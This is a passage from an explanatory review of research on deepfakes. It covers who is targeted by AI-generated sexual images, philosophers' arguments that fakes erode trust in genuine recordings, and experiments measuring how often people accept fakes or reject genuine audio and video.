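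Reports of sexual extortion to the same service have also passed the 2025 total, and 95% of them involve boys, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Those reports include genuine pictures.

### Men report more abuse, but women appear in more fakes

In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported AI-generated image abuse. Umbach and colleagues found a smaller gap for altered images (9.4% of men and 6.6% of women). Among the Australian teenagers, girls suffered more online sexual victimisation overall, but boys were more likely to be targets when it involved AI.

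Counts of the images themselves show the opposite. Girls appeared in 98% of the AI abuse images from early 2026 for which the Internet Watch Foundation recorded age and gender. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for sexual deepfakes of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences, Shultz estimates that women's risk is 33 times men's.

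Shultz counts members "associated with" deepfake pornography as well as those shown in it, so some of the 138 may not appear in a finished fake. Shultz also describes pages that collect a politician's biography and ordinary photographs and link to apps that make nude versions. A visitor can make the fake privately, and a search of public websites would not find it.

Extortion may explain much of the difference between the surveys and the image counts. A blackmailer has to tell the victim about the picture and may never publish it. Someone who makes a fake for his own use, or for a closed group, has reason to hide it from the woman it shows. If blackmailers target men more often, men would know about a larger share of the fakes that show them, while women would still appear in more of the fakes that outsiders can find. Careless or joking answers could also widen the gap if men gave more of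 them. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Women report more harm than men, so the number of victims of each sex is a poor guide to how the harm is distributed. In the RMIT survey, women reported more fear for their safety and more damage to their mental and physical health. In the 2023 survey, which covered all abuse involving intimate images, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, while men were more likely to say they were fine with what happened or found it funny. A politician may also have to choose between publicly denying a fake and letting it circulate unanswered.

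### What happens to victims

Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Victims made up 7% of the adults surveyed, so about 6% of all respondents reported an effect. An "effect" can be anything from a bad week to a lost job, so the 6% doesn't measure how many people suffered serious harm.

Interviews give a better idea of the serious cases. *The harm of deepfakes* lists two studies in which researchers interviewed victims of sexual deepfakes. Flynn and colleagues spoke to 75 people, who described fear, a sense of violation, weight gain, smoking and avoidance. Rousay interviewed five, and their accounts included shame, insomnia, nightmares, intrusive memories, inability to work and suicidality.

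These interviews show that a fake can do such damage, but not how often. Five people are far too few to estimate a rate. Those who agree to talk to a researcher may also be worse affected than most, although the most badly hurt may be the least willing to talk.

Many victims stay silent, so their cases don't appear in official records. In the 2023 survey, 30.9% of people who had suffered any form of intimate image abuse had told nobody. Among the Australian teenagers who had suffered online sexual abuse, 18.7% had told an AI chatbot, while 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline.

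The evidence doesn't show whether a fake hurts more or less than a genuine picture shared without consent. In the 2023 survey, 61.4% of victims of any image-based abuse reported at least one harm, compared with 87% in the RMIT survey, but the two surveys asked about harm differently. Some people in the earlier survey said the abuse had not affected them, often because nobody else had seen the image. Among those who described a harm in their own words, the most common was mistrust of other people, such as partners and friends, which is different from lost trust in recordings.

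## How could fakes make genuine recordings less believable?

A fake can damage trust in genuine recordings without deceiving anyone. Once viewers know that convincing fakes exist, they have a reason to doubt any video, even a genuine one. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that guilty people would benefit from this growing doubt by dismissing real video and audio of themselves as deepfakes. Rini (2020) builds on their work in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* and argues that the doubt is a more serious danger than any false belief a deepfake might spread.

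Philosophers wrote most of the arguments on both sides between 2019 and 2023, when making a convincing deepfake still took skill. The arguments are predictions about what would happen once fakes became easy to make, rather than measurements of actual effects.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Much of what people know about public events comes from testimony, which in philosophy means anything one person tells another. Rini argues that relying on testimony is reasonable because a speaker implies that she means what she says and knows what she is talking about. People who often speak insincerely or without knowledge get a reputation as liars or fools, and the fear of that deters most speakers from doing so.

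Recordings add to the pressure to tell the truth. Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop" (epistemic means "to do with knowledge"). Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her. When he denied it, she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he too had to resign.

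Rini thinks recordings do more good by preventing lies than by exposing them. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have captured it, so even someone who cares little about truth has a reason to be careful. This works even when no recording exists. After firing the FBI director James Comey in 2017, President Trump hinted that there might be tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had made none. Rini thinks the hint backfired because it reminded the public that Comey, who knew about Nixon's tapes, had a strong reason to tell the truth about what happened in the Oval Office.

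If speakers can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, the risk of being recorded no longer restrains them. Rini expects people to learn this from "backstop crises", which are public disputes over whether an important recording is genuine. In one case she imagines, a politician says something offensive in a video interview, and his staff claim that it was an impostor using a live face swap. Experts argue for weeks about blinks and lip movements while the public divides along party lines. Everyone learns from the dispute that a recording can't settle it, whichever side is right.

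A dispute in Gabon came close to this. In late 2018, President Ali Bongo appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months, and some opponents claimed AI had generated it. Bongo later reappeared, so the video was probably genuine, but Rini says the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

Rini's argument is weakest on how much recordings restrain people now. She suspects that false testimony has declined significantly since recording became widespread, but she has no data on it, and some of her own examples suggest otherwise. Nixon, for example, lied even though he had installed the recording system himself. If recordings never did much to keep people honest, losing trust in them would do less harm than she fears. It is easier to show that recordings can expose lies afterwards, and losing that ability would matter even if they do little to deter lying.

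### Why video might not follow photographs

One objection is that people have known for decades that anyone with Photoshop can alter a photograph, yet they still believe one another about as much as before.

Rini distinguishes two ways of learning from a picture. Queen Victoria's dog Looty appears in an oil painting of 1861 and a photograph of 1865. Somebody who wants to know from the painting what Looty looked like has to trust the painter's skill and honesty, much as they would trust a written description. The photograph gives something closer to seeing the dog. Rini fears that deepfakes will reduce video from the status of the photograph to that of the painting. A video would then be only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made it, so it could no longer serve as an independent check on what people say.

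She then gives four reasons why this could happen to video even though Photoshop did not cause a catastrophe. Video grips people more than still images do, so finding it unreliable may shock them more. Machine learning could also produce fakes as fast as people now write fake news, until viewers give up trying to sort true from false.

Another of her reasons is that a forger can make a fake to answer a specific challenge. In 2016, a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that none of the many cameras present had caught it. Journalists then found two videos that had, shot from different angles. Those videos were persuasive because nobody could have faked them overnight.

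The last reason is that video may have protected photographs. When a photograph in 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for a video to find out what had happened. If people have kept some faith in photographs because they could check them against video, that is no evidence that they will keep their faith in video too. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she was not sure there was another ledge below video. Axios suggested 3D video as a possible replacement because it was still hard and expensive to make, but that advantage would last only until the tools improved.

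### How much a video can prove

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, raises a similar worry by asking how much information a video carries. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea with Fallis's comparison to snakes. A coral snake's coloured pattern warns predators that it is venomous. Some king snakes have a very similar pattern but no venom. The more of these king snakes there are, the less reliably the pattern indicates venom, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

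A video is evidence of an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. In the opening example, a resident filmed a planning official accepting an envelope of cash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20,000 planning officials, one in 20 takes bribes, and a fifth of those who do are caught on video. That makes 200 genuine videos. While faking is expensive, one honest official in 1,000 is the victim of a convincing fake, which adds 19 fake videos. A viewer who sees one of these videos can be 91% sure that the official is corrupt (200 out of 219). If cheap tools raise the number of fakes to one for every 20 honest officials, there are 950 fakes, and the figure drops to 17% (200 out of 1,150), even though the genuine videos haven't changed.

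Fallis and Rini disagree about what kind of loss this is. Rini thinks video stops being evidence we can use to check testimony. Fallis thinks it carries less information than before, though the reduction could be large or small. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) uses research on animal signals to argue that this reduction may be small. On this view, deepfakes might well make videos misleading more often and still pose a negligible threat to knowledge.

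A signal that has lost much of its information can also remain useful, depending on how sure somebody has to be before acting. A hawk does well to avoid every snake with a coral snake's pattern, even if most are harmless, because attacking them all would sooner or later get it a fatal bite. In the invented town, a 17% chance that the official takes bribes is still more than three times the rate among officials in general. That might justify looking at his bank account, but it wouldn't justify sacking him.

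### How the share of fakes changes what a viewer should believe

The bribery example assumes that viewers can't tell a fake by inspecting it. In practice they can, a little. Let p be the share of recordings that are fake, r the chance that a genuine recording passes a viewer's inspection, and f the chance that a fake passes. The chance that a recording which passed is genuine is then

(1 − p)r ÷ [(1 − p)r + pf].

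The top line is the share of all recordings that are genuine and pass. The bottom line adds the fakes that pass as well.

In one listening experiment, which used voices without video, people accepted 64% of genuine recordings and 29% of fakes. If 100 of 1,000 recordings were fake, such listeners would accept 576 genuine recordings and 29 fakes, so 95% of what they accepted would be genuine. If 500 were fake, they would accept 320 genuine recordings and 145 fakes, and that share would fall to 69%. The table also includes rates for silent video from Xue and colleagues, whose viewers accepted 63.5% of genuine clips and 38.5% of AI clips.

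| Share of recordings that are fake | Accepted voice recordings that are genuine | Accepted video clips that are genuine | Rejected voice recordings that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 10% | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| 50% | 69% | 62% | 34% |
| 90% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The last column is the most relevant to distrust. When a tenth of recordings are fake, more than four-fifths of the ones listeners reject are genuine, so sounding wrong is a poor reason to dismiss a recording. Listening also adds only a little to the case for accepting one. A listener who knew only that a tenth were fake could be 90% sure that any recording was genuine before playing it, and 95% sure of one they accepted after listening.

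Making fakes more common does more damage than making them more convincing. Suppose a tenth of recordings are fake, and 95% of those that pass inspection are genuine. If fakes improved until they passed as often as genuine recordings, inspection would be pointless, but 90% of the recordings that passed would still be genuine. If fakes instead stayed as detectable as they are today but made up half of all recordings, that figure would fall from 95% to 69%.

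This calculation wrongly treats p as a single number. Harris asks what about fakes weakens genuine recordings, and rejects two simple answers. The first is that only the number of existing fakes matters. Suppose a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of him using a slur, but cancel the plan because a genuine one turns up. No such fake exists, yet viewers could easily have been watching one. The second is that the mere ability to make fakes is enough. Anybody can lie, yet people still learn a great deal from what others tell them.

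For Harris, p is the propensity of convincing, relevant fakes to turn up in a given setting, which depends on motive as well as ability. People have good reason to fake a politician using a slur and almost none to fake him saying a platitude, although both would be equally easy to make. Most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and Harris doubts that they made a video of a politician's speech much less believable. The share of all online videos that are fake, even if someone could count it, would therefore be the wrong p for almost any particular video.

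People's trust in recordings also depends on how common they think fakes are, and their estimate may be far from the truth. If 2% of recordings are fake but a listener thinks half are, she will be 69% sure that a recording she accepts is genuine, when she could be 99% sure if she knew the true share. News stories about deepfakes could lower trust in this way even if the number of fakes stayed the same. A listener who thinks fakes are rare when they are common is an easier target for fraud.

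Fakes could undermine what people know without making them doubt anything. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, imagines a radiologist checking a batch of scans for lung cancer after a hacker has added deepfake tumours to all but one. The radiologist happens to read the unaltered scan and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour. Matthews denies that the radiologist knows this, because he was right only by luck and would have been wrong about any other scan in the batch. The radiologist's lack of knowledge is a real problem, but he still trusts the scans completely. The harm comes when he reads the next scan and mistakes its fake tumour for a real one.

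### Trust in the source

Harris's paper *Video on demand* argues that fears of a general collapse in knowledge are overblown, because a video's power to convince comes partly from who supplies it, and better fakes do little to change that. Viewers may dismiss a very realistic video from a dubious source and accept a blurry one from a source they trust.

Harris compares watching videos to collecting sweets at Halloween. Even if the urban legends about poisoned sweets were true, children could still safely collect sweets from houses their parents knew. Likewise, viewers can learn from videos on channels they trust, however many fakes circulate elsewhere.

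In the formula, each source has its own p. Suppose 1 in 1,000 videos from a careful broadcaster is fake, compared with 30% of videos from unknown accounts. With the voice rates from the listening experiment, an accepted recording from the broadcaster is genuine more than 99.9% of the time, and one from an unknown account 84% of the time. A flood of fakes on unknown accounts would not change the broadcaster's figure. Sorell (2022) makes a related point about whole countries in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, arguing that deepfakes can be harmful, but that their power to do major harm in liberal democracies with sophisticated mass media depends heavily on other conditions.

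Matthews objects that Harris assumes deepfakes will stay as slow to make and as uneven in quality as they were. The objection was fair, and the tools have since improved greatly, but it does not address the main argument. If viewers judge a video by its source, they can ignore a perfect fake from an unknown account as easily as a bad one.

Fakes can still reach viewers through trusted sources. In July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users to promote a bitcoin scam. Responding to this case in *Video on demand*, Harris argues that breaking into a trusted account is much harder than making a deepfake, and that better security can make it harder still. Viewers can also trust the wrong sources. A viewer who relies on a partisan channel will believe its fakes and dismiss genuine videos from its rivals, and the advice to trust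 good sources doesn't help her work out which ones are good.

A deeper reply is that Harris has conceded Rini's point. If viewers believe a video because they trust the broadcaster, they are relying on testimony and can no longer use the video to check it. Habgood-Coote, another critic of the pessimists, says that Rini would see it this way. Losing that check might not be a disaster, because broadcasters, newspapers and witnesses can check one another, as they did before recordings existed, and a liar risks being caught by any of them. Rini doubts that people could go back to this quickly, since nobody alive in rich countries has had to manage without recordings. She also doubts that nineteenth-century habits of trust would work with instant global communication.

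### Forgers have always been at work

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks that Rini misdescribes what people were trusting when they trusted recordings. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and on the standards they kept to. On this view, someone who watches a recording may not trust any particular photographer, but she likewise depends on a practice in which most people who make and publish pictures follow certain rules and get into trouble for breaking them. Deepfakes add to the rule-breaking and so make video less reliable, but they don't turn it into a different kind of evidence, because it always depended on people.

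The history of photography supports the idea that fakes can make genuine recordings less believable. Early cameras could not capture land and sky in a single exposure, so photographers combined two negatives, and many reused the same sky. William Mumler made and sold "spirit photographs" by exposing a plate more than once, and convinced much of the public that they were real. After his trial in 1869, a writer in the *New York World* asked who could now trust a photograph, and feared for private reputations and for future historians.

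Two years later, after the fall of the Paris Commune, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of its supporters committing atrocities. He had photographed the streets, posed actors separately, put the heads of real Communards on the actors' bodies and touched up the joins. Some footage of the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed naval battles that film-makers had staged with toy boats. In the 1920s, the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated its scandals with composite photographs, many of them sexual pictures of women. These were fairly close precursors of the deepfakes that began on Reddit.

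Photographs became more trustworthy without any new way of detecting forgeries. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher, who describes how American reporters in the 1880s openly added invented details to their stories and called it faking. By the late 1890s, reporters were presenting themselves as professionals committed to facts, and "fake" had become an insult. Press photographers then went through the same change. Altering a picture could now damage a photographer's reputation, and manipulated news photographs became less common after the 1930s.

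This history counts strongly against the claims that deepfakes are unprecedented and that forgery must destroy trust. It is less reassuring about how quickly trust recovers, since readers of the *New York World* worried about fake photographs in 1869 and the *Graphic* was still printing its composites about 60 years later. It also doesn't show how much people believed photographs in the meantime. We have the forgers' pictures but no surveys of the people who saw them, so viewers may have been more doubtful or more gullible than Habgood-Coote's account suggests.

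The social pressure also worked on people who had something to lose. A newspaper could refuse to employ a photographer who faked pictures, but an anonymous account has no job to lose and often no reputation. Habgood-Coote hopes that online communities could police fakes themselves, and cites a 2014 campaign in which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. The campaign succeeded, but it targeted a particular group of impostors, and its members knew the community the impostors were imitating. Viewers have much less to help them judge a stranger's video of an unfamiliar place.

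One part of Habgood-Coote's case is now out of date. It relied on the poor quality of the deepfakes then in circulation, such as a 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky in which his head was not centred on his neck, and on the skill and large collections of images needed to make better ones. A consumer can now make a talking likeness from a selfie and a short voice recording. But the argument about social rules would still hold if fakes were perfect, and so would Harris's argument about sources.

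### A video from a stranger

Anonymous bystander footage is the hardest case for both critics. The resident who filmed the planning official has no trusted channel and doesn't belong to a profession that could punish a forger. Plenty of people might also want to fake a video of an official taking a bribe. Harris's own account of propensity implies that fakes weaken this kind of recording most.

Harris largely accepts this. *Real Fakes* describes the danger as mainly to knowledge from unfamiliar channels, and Harris admits that people who rely only on familiar ones will miss some truths. The townspeople who ignore the resident's video are following sensible advice, and as a result they keep a corrupt official.

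Habgood-Coote's position handles this case better, because a practice of checking can include a stranger's video. A local newspaper could ask for the original file, visit the spot where the resident stood, and look for other people who were there. If it then published the video, viewers could trust the newspaper's work instead of the stranger. But this requires a local newspaper that has a reporter to spare and is willing to annoy the planning office. Bystander video was valuable partly because neighbours could watch it and make up their own minds without waiting for a newspaper to check it.

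A second recording would help, as it did in the Lewandowski case, but only if someone else made it. A forger who can make one clip may be able to make another from a different angle, so reporters would have to confirm that two people were filming by finding both of them.

Lost trust in video would harm some people more than others. In a footnote she credits to Daniel Saunders, Rini observes that reliable video has sometimes let members of marginalised groups confront a disbelieving public, as with smartphone videos of American police brutality against Black people. People often believe a police officer over the person he has hit, and a video could make up the difference. If video becomes only as believable as the person who made it, the people whose word counts least will lose that advantage first. More powerful people have other ways to correct the record, as when a misquoted chief executive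 calls a press conference. Habgood-Coote also expects minorities to suffer the worst harms of deepfakes, though mainly through racist and sexist propaganda.

Even with these cases, the critics are right about most of what people watch. Viewers can still learn from football matches, news bulletins and their friends' holiday videos, because they know where these come from and few people have a reason to fake them. Rini's fear holds for recordings by unknown people that show powerful people doing wrong. These are a tiny share of all video, but they include many of the recordings that a town or a country would most regret ignoring.

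The resident could counter doubts about the video by giving a name and handing over the phone. Neighbours could then judge the witness as well as the video, and a signed record from the camera might add some support. But the official would also learn who had filmed him, and the resident may have posted the video anonymously to prevent that.

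## Do people now doubt genuine recordings more?

Rini, Fallis and other philosophers predicted that fakes would make genuine recordings less believable. To find out whether this has happened, researchers would have to test people on genuine recordings and repeat the test years later. They have come close once, with audio alone.

### The listening game of 2021 and 2026

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) describes an online game in which players heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was authentic or fake. They could replay a clip as often as they liked, and they learned after each answer whether they were right. The results cover 14,912 rounds played by 472 people, with fakes from 13 speech systems.

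Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used the same game with newer fakes, and 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments. The fakes came from 138 systems, including commercial services and programs that generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that players caught | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips that players accepted | 72.7% | 64.1% |
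| Genuine clips that players called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong report the accuracy figures, and the last two rows follow from them. d′ is z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21 for 2021, and z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92 for 2026.

Müller and Choong call the result a "skepticism shift", arguing that players notice the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before but have come to distrust real speech. The drop in d′ suggests, however, that players also became worse at telling the two apart and kept catching fakes only because they said "fake" more readily.

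Players became worse at telling fake clips from genuine ones (lower sensitivity) but also more inclined to answer "fake" (response bias), so the share of fakes they caught barely changed. If only the response bias had changed, they would have caught about 76% of the fakes and accepted 69% of the genuine clips. If only their sensitivity had fallen, both figures would have been about 68%. Lower sensitivity therefore accounts for about 5 of the 8.6 percentage points by which acceptance of genuine clips fell, and the change in response bias accounts for the other 3.5.

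The phrase "skepticism shift" is easier to defend if it refers to how suspicious a clip had to sound before players called it fake. Suppose genuine clips sounded the same in both years while fakes came to sound more like them. Players who kept their 2021 standard would still have called 27% of genuine clips fake, but they would have caught only about 62% of the new fakes. Players instead accepted weaker signs of fakery, so they caught 71% but also called more genuine clips fake. On this reading, better fakes made players more suspicious, but with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, their overall accuracy would have been about 68% under either standard.

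Some of the fakes were hard to spot. Players caught 65.4% of those from commercial services and the chatbot-like systems, compared with 74.9% of the rest. Müller and Choong's detection program still correctly classified 94.5% of the clips as real or fake.

### Why the two years are hard to compare

The biggest problem is that the genuine clips changed. In 2021 they all came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection made for testing detection programs. In 2026 they came from three other collections. Developers commonly train speech systems on one of these, LJSpeech, so some of its genuine clips may sound like those systems' output. If the new genuine clips sounded more artificial, people would have called more of them fake even if they trusted recordings as much as in 2021.

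The 2026 players had also had less practice. Müller and colleagues dropped anyone who had played fewer than ten rounds, while Müller and Choong dropped only those with fewer than five. Players completed an average of about 32 rounds in 2021 and 20 in 2026. Practice improves accuracy, which in 2026 was 67.0% over players' first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. Having more beginners may therefore explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

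Players may have leaned toward answering "fake" partly because they were given more fakes. Müller and Choong set the game to play a genuine clip half the time, but their overall accuracy figure of 68.7% is too high for an even mix of genuine clips (64.1%) and fakes (71.2%). Unless they averaged the answers in some other way, about 65% of the judgments concerned fakes. Players saw the right answer after every round, so they could have learned that "fake" was the better guess. The 2021 figures are too close together to show whether that year's split was more even.

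The results also come from people who chose to play a game about deepfakes, in English, and were not told who was speaking or why. This makes the results a poor guide to how often people doubt a voicemail from a relative. Müller works for a German research institute and for Resemble AI, a voice-AI company whose systems are among those in the test. The data are public, so others can check the analysis.

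The game is still the best evidence that people have become more likely to reject genuine recordings. The rise from 27 to 36 false alarms per 100 genuine clips is large and, with this many judgments, unlikely to be chance. But this is a single comparison that covers only voices, and nobody has yet established how much of the rise is due to changes in people's attitudes and how much to changes in the clips.

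### How often people reject genuine video

The recent video studies were each done once, so they can show how often people doubt genuine video but not whether they doubt it more than before.

In the test by Xue and colleagues, viewers on average favored neither answer, but those who were overconfident in their answers tended to call videos human-made. Overconfidence was therefore linked more to mistaking AI-generated videos for human-made ones than to the reverse. The viewers tested by Sarfraz and colleagues also mistook AI-generated videos for genuine ones slightly more often than the reverse, but their judgments varied greatly with the subject of the clip. They wrongly called about 52% of genuine nature footage AI-generated.

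Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested videos closer to those that affect public life. They collected genuine footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and used nine video generators to make new clips from the first frame of each video. Twenty trained students judged the clips one at a time, without seeing their source, and could answer "uncertain".

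They mistook 33.9% of the generated clips for real ones and 22.8% of the genuine clips for generated ones. They were therefore more likely to miss a fake than to doubt a genuine clip, even though always answering "generated" would have been right about 90% of the time. On average, they mistook about 41% of the clips from closed-source generators for real, compared with 26% of those from open-source generators, whose code anyone can download. The highest rate was 52%, for the closed-source generator Seedance 2.0.

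Individual students differed widely from the average. Although they had the same training, one accepted only 14% of the genuine crisis clips and another accepted 93%.

In the face-swap experiment by Arisoy and colleagues, the 24 participants also accepted fakes more often than they rejected genuine clips. They accepted 29.6% of the fakes and rejected 13.3% of the genuine clips, excluding a set of human look-alikes that the researchers also used. With famous people, they accepted 31.9% of fakes and rejected 9.6% of genuine clips. With actors they had only just seen introduced, the pattern reversed, and they accepted 20.4% of fakes and rejected 28.2% of genuine clips.

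This result may reflect the question participants were asked rather than distrust of genuine videos of strangers. The researchers asked whether the person in the clip was the one they had introduced, not whether the clip was fake, so a participant could reject a genuine clip just by failing to recognise an unfamiliar actor.

Wegmann and colleagues asked more directly whether a video had "been digitally altered", and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. In their 2023 experiment with a synthetic presenter, 14% of people who saw the unaltered video said it had been altered and 39% didn't know. Of those who saw the version with a synthetic face and voice, 18% said it was unaltered and 28% didn't know. People were slightly more likely to miss an alteration than to wrongly report one, but in both groups more people were unsure than wrong. In experiments that only allow "real" or "fake" as answers,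 unsure people have to guess, and if they guessed at random, they would call half of the genuine clips fake.

Still portraits are easier to judge. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on the team's earlier test of 1,667 adults, who judged 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of AI versions correctly. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties, yet no age group favoured answering "real" or "AI". Older participants rejected more genuine photographs and accepted more fakes because they found the task harder. People can therefore reject more genuine images without becoming more suspicious in general.

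| Study | What people judged | Fakes they took for genuine | Genuine recordings they called fake | Which errors were more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 28.8% | 35.9% | False alarms |
| Xue and colleagues | AI-generated scenes | 38.5% | 36.5% | About even |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | AI-generated scenes | 43% | 36% | Misses |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis footage | 33.9% | 22.8% | Misses |
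| Arisoy and colleagues | Face swaps | 29.6% | 13.3% | Misses |
| Wegmann and colleagues | A presenter with a synthetic face and voice | 18% | 14% | Slightly more misses |
| Kim and colleagues | Still portraits | 15.3% | 14.3% | About even |

None of the video studies found more false alarms than misses. This is some evidence against the idea that viewers now presume video to be fake, though the balance depends heavily on the clips chosen, because very good fakes produce more misses and odd-looking genuine footage produces more false alarms. Even so, viewers rejected between an eighth and a third of genuine clips, which is a lot, especially when their only evidence was how the clips looked.

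People also watch videos differently when they are being tested on spotting fakes than when they are just watching, according to the eye-movement study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026). Whether they thought a video was real affected where they looked, but whether it was real made no significant difference. Arisoy and colleagues similarly found that participants spent longer looking at clips they went on to reject, including genuine ones. Suspicious viewers seem to search for flaws, which are common in compressed or badly lit phone footage.

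### The first experiment on uncertainty

In 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick published the first experiment on whether deepfakes leave people less sure of what is true. They used an existing deepfake in which Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, calls Donald Trump a "dipshit". They randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch one of three versions. Two were clips, lasting four and 26 seconds, that left out the explanation that the video was fake. The shorter one contained little beyond the insult. The full version included the explanation.

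After watching, participants were asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit". About 16% said yes, and this share was almost the same in all three groups. More people said they didn't know after watching the clips that hid the trick (35.1% for the four-second clip and 36.9% for the 26-second one) than after watching the full video, which revealed it (27.5%).

Vaccari and Chadwick also asked respondents how much they trusted political news on social media, before and after the video. They found that the deceptive clips reduced trust indirectly. The clips raised the share of uncertain respondents by 8.5 percentage points, and uncertain respondents reported 0.175 points less trust than others who had started at the same level. The indirect effect was therefore about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175), which is tiny if the four possible answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", are one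 point apart.

The experiment found no statistically significant direct effect on trust. Adding the direct estimate of +0.005 to the indirect effect gives a total difference of about a hundredth of a point. The results therefore suggest one way deepfakes might reduce trust, but they don't show that watching one deepfake makes people noticeably less trusting.

The indirect effect also depends on the assumption that no other factor, such as disliking the video, made respondents both unsure about Obama and less trusting. Vaccari and Chadwick could not rule this out by randomly assigning the videos, because respondents' uncertainty was not itself randomly assigned. Controlling for earlier trust deals with only part of this problem.

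The experiment had no group that watched an ordinary video instead of a deepfake, so it can't show how uncertain people would have been without seeing one. The deceptive clips may have created uncertainty, or the explanation in the full video may have removed uncertainty that people already had. The word "ever" in the question may also have led some careful respondents to say they didn't know what Obama had called Trump in private, although this should have affected all three groups equally.

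Respondents never judged a genuine recording in the experiment, although it is often cited as evidence of lost trust in recordings. Those who answered "I don't know" were doubting a fake, which is better than believing it. This doubt becomes a problem if people extend it to genuine videos.

### Whether the doubt carries over

Nobody appears to have repeated Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment directly, but a later one addresses some of the questions it left open. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (*After Deception*, 2024) showed 951 people in Germany either genuine or fake news material, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They then told participants whether the material was fake and compared their answers from before and after they were told.

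People who learned they had watched or heard a fake rated media as less credible afterwards, while people who had received genuine material did not. A fake voice lowered ratings about as much as a fake video. This supports the idea that a fake can harm the credibility of other material, and the study had a comparison group, which the British experiment lacked.

The drop came when people discovered the deception. A deepfake that nobody exposes would not cause this drop, although it might do other damage. Exposing fakes may therefore make people trust genuine media less, even when it corrects a false belief.

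People in both groups also became less confident that they could tell real media from fake. This included people who had seen or heard only genuine news, so taking part in a study about deception was apparently enough to lower their confidence. Losing confidence in one's own judgement is different from thinking recordings are unreliable, but people who feel unable to judge a video have less reason to rely on it.

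The smaller experiment by Wolf and colleagues with labelled AI videos suggests the same, but both experiments measured answers shortly after exposure. People's doubt may fade within hours, or it may grow slightly with each fake they discover.

Deciding between these would take a study that followed the same people for months or years, and none appears to have done so with genuine recordings. Müller and Choong don't know whether anyone played in both years, because their players were anonymous. A useful follow-up would test the same people on the same genuine clips each year, with few fakes mixed in and "I don't know" as a possible answer. It would also need a new group each year to check whether the regular participants had just become better at the test.

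### Doubting a clip, distrusting video and distrusting the news

"Lost trust" can mean doubting a particular clip, saying that video in general is unreliable, or having less faith in news organisations. These are easy to confuse. Vaccari and Chadwick's summary of their experiment for the Washington Post ran under the headline *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, although they had asked only about news on social media. Chadwick (2020) wrote in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* that the newspaper's editors had changed the headline without asking and that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

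People who doubt a particular clip may still believe its message. In Wegmann and colleagues' experiment, more than half of those who watched the unaltered video of the presenter either thought it had been altered or didn't know. Yet the same group gave its message an average credibility rating of 6.2 out of 7. The video explained how viruses work, and viewers could accept the explanation without being sure the footage was genuine. They might also have counted ordinary editing as alteration. Doubt would matter more for a video of an official taking a bribe, because the footage itself is the evidence.

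Viewers who thought the presenter's video had been altered tended to find it less credible, whether or not they were right. The correlation was moderate, at −0.40 across the whole experiment. Suspecting that a genuine video is fake therefore seems to make viewers find it somewhat less credible, but not dismiss it.

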